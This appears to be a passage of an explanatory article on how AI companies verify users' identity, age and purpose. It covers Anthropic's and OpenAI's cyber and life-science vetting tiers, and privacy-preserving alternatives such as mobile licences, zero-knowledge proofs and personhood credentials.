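Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI also vets people who want help with advanced cybersecurity work. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, which makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Persona handles the identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI warns that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

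### Google, Meta and xAI

These three companies have mostly focused on age. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compared OpenAI's system to YouTube, where Google had been cracking down on accounts without a verified age since 2025. Google's software estimates age from activity such as searches and the kinds of videos a person watches. An adult whose age it gets wrong can show an ID or take a selfie. It's less clear how this affects Gemini, Google's chatbot.

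Since 2022, Meta has required some Instagram users to provide an ID or a video selfie when they try to change their stated age from under 18 to over 18. In January 2026, it paused access to its AI characters for teenagers, including people who claimed to be adults but whom its software flagged as suspected teenagers.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, seems to have asked for the least. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge who tried the adult setting on Grok's video generator had to enter only a date of birth. None of the three companies appears to have announced an ID check against chatbot misuse like Anthropic's, but their rules change often, and the Grok example is more than a year old.

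| Company and check | Who faces it | What they must show | Who checks it | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Some individuals and organisations | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie; business details for organisations | Persona | Probably access to Claude |
| OpenAI, programming interface | Organisations that want certain models or features | Government ID, business records or both; sometimes a selfie | OpenAI's instructions don't name a company | Only the extra models or features |
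| OpenAI, ChatGPT age check | Users whom software takes for minors | Selfie, government ID or both | Persona | The adult version of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT in Italy | Users who get a compulsory notice | Selfie, government ID or both | Persona, or Stripe after deactivation | Access to ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Applicants who do security work | Government ID, security key, intended use | Persona for the ID, OpenAI for the rest | Only the extra cyber access |
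| Google | Users whom software takes for minors | Government ID or selfie | Unclear | Adult settings |
| Meta | Some Instagram users who say they are adults | Government ID or video selfie | Meta or Yoti | Adult settings |
| xAI | Grok users who open adult features | Date of birth, as of August 2025 | Apparently nobody | Those features |

### What was new in April 2026

Before April, OpenAI's best-documented checks on ChatGPT users were about age, and its ID check for organisations controlled access to extra models. Anthropic announced that it might ask individual users to verify their identity, including during routine checks, to prevent abuse and enforce its rules. A Claude user who refused could apparently lose access they already had, which was a harsher penalty than OpenAI's outside Italy.

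Anthropic may not have been the first AI company to check IDs. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that the company "occasionally" needs more information for compliance and security, such as a copy of a government ID, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI doesn't say when it first published the page, so the page doesn't establish which company started first. It is safer to credit Anthropic with the first prominent announcement of such a policy than with the first ID check.

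### Anthropic's vetting programmes

Anthropic also has checks that people choose to apply for. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals use its models with fewer blocks on legitimate work. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
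| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking for weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

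The identity and business requirements for Defense Access match those on Anthropic's general ID page, so the programme is the clearest known example of the "certain capabilities" that can lead to an ID check. It also shows one use of the business verification that Anthropic added over the summer. Applicants know what they get in return, and if Anthropic turns them down, they keep the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

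Approved organisations must protect their accounts too. Defense Access requires them to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules limit how long a stolen key works, which ID checks don't do. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a victim's API key for about three weeks would have needed a new one after seven days at most.

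The most capable model in these programmes is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards, and anyone can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says access is for "vetted organizations", which apply through the Cyber Verification Program or, for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program. But Anthropic also says every cyber tier includes Mythos models, and individuals can apply for the lowest tier. Either some individuals can get Mythos 5.2, or one of the two descriptions is out of date.

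The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer. In August, Anthropic was still setting up an access programme with the US government and had just enrolled its first participants. Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use the less capable Opus models. By November, researchers could apply for more access. OpenAI's similar *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

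### Checking who someone is, where they work and what they want to do

Checking someone's employer involves different records from checking their identity. The checker has to confirm that the person works there and that the organisation does what it claims.

For Red Team Access, a small penetration testing firm that has no recognised accreditation must provide all of these:

- a business registration at least one year old
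- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A shell company set up last week would fail, even if its director had a perfectly genuine passport.

Purpose is harder to check because it concerns what someone will do next. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A qualified tester could still use the same access to break into an ex-partner's email. Her passport, job and certificates would be genuine, so only monitoring would have much chance of catching her. That explains why Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data.

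Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to banks' KYC rules, under which a bank identifies its customers, learns what normal activity looks like for them and examines risky customers more closely. Claude's ordinary ID check mostly covers the first of these three steps, so it does only a small part of what KYC rules require.

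### Phone numbers and payment cards

Anthropic may be able to learn some of what it wants to know about users without seeing a passport. The simplest alternative is to send a code to the user's phone. OpenAI does this by text message and, in 12 countries, by WhatsApp, according to its *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*. The service learns the phone number, including its country code. The phone company may see that the service sent a text, and it often knows the subscriber's name.

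When a user pays by card, the service learns some card details and usually a billing name, while the bank learns that its customer paid for Claude. Phone and card checks both make it more expensive to open many accounts, and both give a hint about location. Neither is strong evidence of age, since teenagers can have phones and cards. Phone companies can sometimes confirm that a subscriber is an adult, and PlayStation's *Age verification frequently asked questions* lists a mobile number check through Yoti, alongside a face scan and an ID.

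These methods were widely available in 2026, and Anthropic already used them. But people can get around them by renting or borrowing numbers, as the Iranian propaganda institutions in Anthropic's September report did.

### Estimating age from a face

Age estimation software uses a picture of the face instead of a document, so no document issuer learns anything. The company that runs the check handles the picture, but it can send the service only "over 18" or "not sure". This method was also common in 2026, and Claude's age checks through Yoti used it.

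Age estimation serves only one of Anthropic's purposes, keeping out people under 18. Estimates are often wrong by a few years, so a service that wants to exclude 17-year-olds has to require an estimated age well above 18, perhaps 23. Many adults aged 18 to 22 then need another way to prove their age. If the only other way is a passport, they are no better off than with an ID check.

### Mobile driving licences and the European wallet

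A mobile driving licence is a digitally signed driving licence that an authority issues to a person's phone. More than a dozen US states offer one. The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a broader app for holding official documents, and under European law member states have until late December 2026 to provide at least one. In early December, a company could therefore not yet expect every European user to have one.

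Both support selective disclosure, which means sending some of a document's details and withholding the rest. Suppose Anthropic accepts mobile licences, and Anna, a Russian citizen who lives in Arizona, has one. Anthropic wants to check that she is over 18 and lives in a supported region.

1. When Arizona issues the licence, it stores each detail separately, including her name, "over 18: yes" and "country of residence: US". It adds a different random number, called a salt, to each detail and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short code that is practically impossible to reverse.
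2. Arizona signs the list of codes with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with Arizona's public key.
3. Claude's check asks for two details, age over 18 and country of residence. Anna sees the request on her phone and approves it.
4. Her phone sends those two details with their salts, the complete list of codes and Arizona's signature. It also signs a random number that the check has just sent, using a key that stays on the phone. A thief who copied an earlier response couldn't use it again.
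5. The check recalculates the codes for the two details, finds them on the list and verifies both signatures. Anthropic then looks up the US on its list of supported countries.

For each detail, the calculation is:

code = hash(salt, name of the detail, value)

The salts matter because a century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates. Without a salt, Anthropic could calculate the code for every date and see which one matched Anna's.

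Anthropic learns that an adult with an Arizona licence lives in the US, but not her name, birth date, address or nationality. Arizona doesn't learn that she used the licence, because the check needs only the state's public key. The standard for mobile licences also lets the service fetch details from the issuer, which could then record every use. A company that wants to protect privacy should avoid that option.

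This method would enforce the age rule very well and the location rule partly. Anna might be using Claude on holiday in Moscow, which Anthropic's rules forbid, and her licence wouldn't show it. The two details also wouldn't let Anthropic recognise her if it had banned her before. The list of codes might, since it stays the same each time she shows the same copy of the licence. But that would also let other companies compare their records and follow her from site to site. Wallets can prevent this tracking by holding many single-use copies, which makes banned users harder to recognise.

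### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anna's phone revealed that she lives in the US and that Arizona issued her licence, neither of which Anthropic strictly needed to know. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For Anna, the statement could be:

*I have a licence and a signature such that an accepted authority's signature on the licence is valid, the licence gives my age as over 18, and my country of residence is on Anthropic's list.*

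Her phone computes a proof from the licence and sends it to Anthropic, which checks it against the public keys of the authorities it accepts. Producing a valid proof without a suitable licence would take an impractical amount of computing power. Anthropic learns only that the whole statement is true, and the issuer learns nothing.

Google added this kind of proof to its phone wallet for age checks in 2025 and published the code. In 2026 the technology was available for simple age checks on some phones, but a global company couldn't yet rely on it for all its users.

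A pure zero-knowledge proof is almost too private for Anthropic's other purposes. Anna could produce 5,000 separate proofs for 5,000 accounts, and Anthropic couldn't tell that they all came from her, which would help resellers.

### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues address this problem by proposing a credential that proves its holder is a real person without showing which one. The proposal mainly requires that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to trace how people use them, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

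One way to do this is to put a secret number in each credential and have the phone calculate a pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = hash(secret number, name of the service)

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone did the calculation correctly. Anna would always have the same pseudonym at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI, and the two companies couldn't match them. If Anthropic banned her pseudonym, she couldn't return with the same credential.

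The issuer has to learn enough about Anna to check that she doesn't already have a credential, but it doesn't learn that she uses Claude. Anthropic learns that one person is behind one account. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts would have been limited to one, or to three if Anthropic accepted credentials from three issuers that didn't compare their records. This would help Anthropic stop repeat offenders and mass-produced accounts without giving it a name to attach to anyone's conversations.

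Personhood credentials wouldn't prove age or location unless the issuer added those details. They also remove most of the deterrence that comes from the police being able to find someone. People could still rent out their credentials, as some reportedly rent out their faces for $7.

If Anna loses her phone and her replacement credential has a new secret number, a ban no longer applies to her. Keeping the old number avoids this, but requires a safe way to recover it.

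No widely accepted credential of this kind existed in 2026. The nearest large example is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't signed up before, and many people who dislike showing a passport would presumably dislike an iris scan more.

### Why Claude refuses digital IDs

Anthropic refuses all digital and mobile IDs, so Anna couldn't use her licence on Claude today. OpenAI also refuses them for its organisation check.

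There are sensible reasons for this. A photo of a licence on a phone screen proves very little, because anyone can make a convincing image of one. To check a digital licence properly, the software has to request it from the wallet and verify the signatures, and Anthropic would need to decide which issuers to trust in dozens of countries. Most Claude users don't have such a licence yet, so Anthropic would still need the existing check. A yes-or-no answer about age also wouldn't help a company much in recognising people it has banned.

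The case against refusing digital IDs is stronger for users who have one. In the US government's tests, most products were bad at spotting fake physical documents, whereas a forger can't produce a valid digital signature without the issuer's private key. A wallet can also send a name and portrait when a service needs them, so Anthropic could accept digital licences and still identify its users. Some blind users might also find it easier to approve a request on their phone than to line up a card and then their face in front of a camera.

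Age checks, which need only one answer, would be the obvious place to start.
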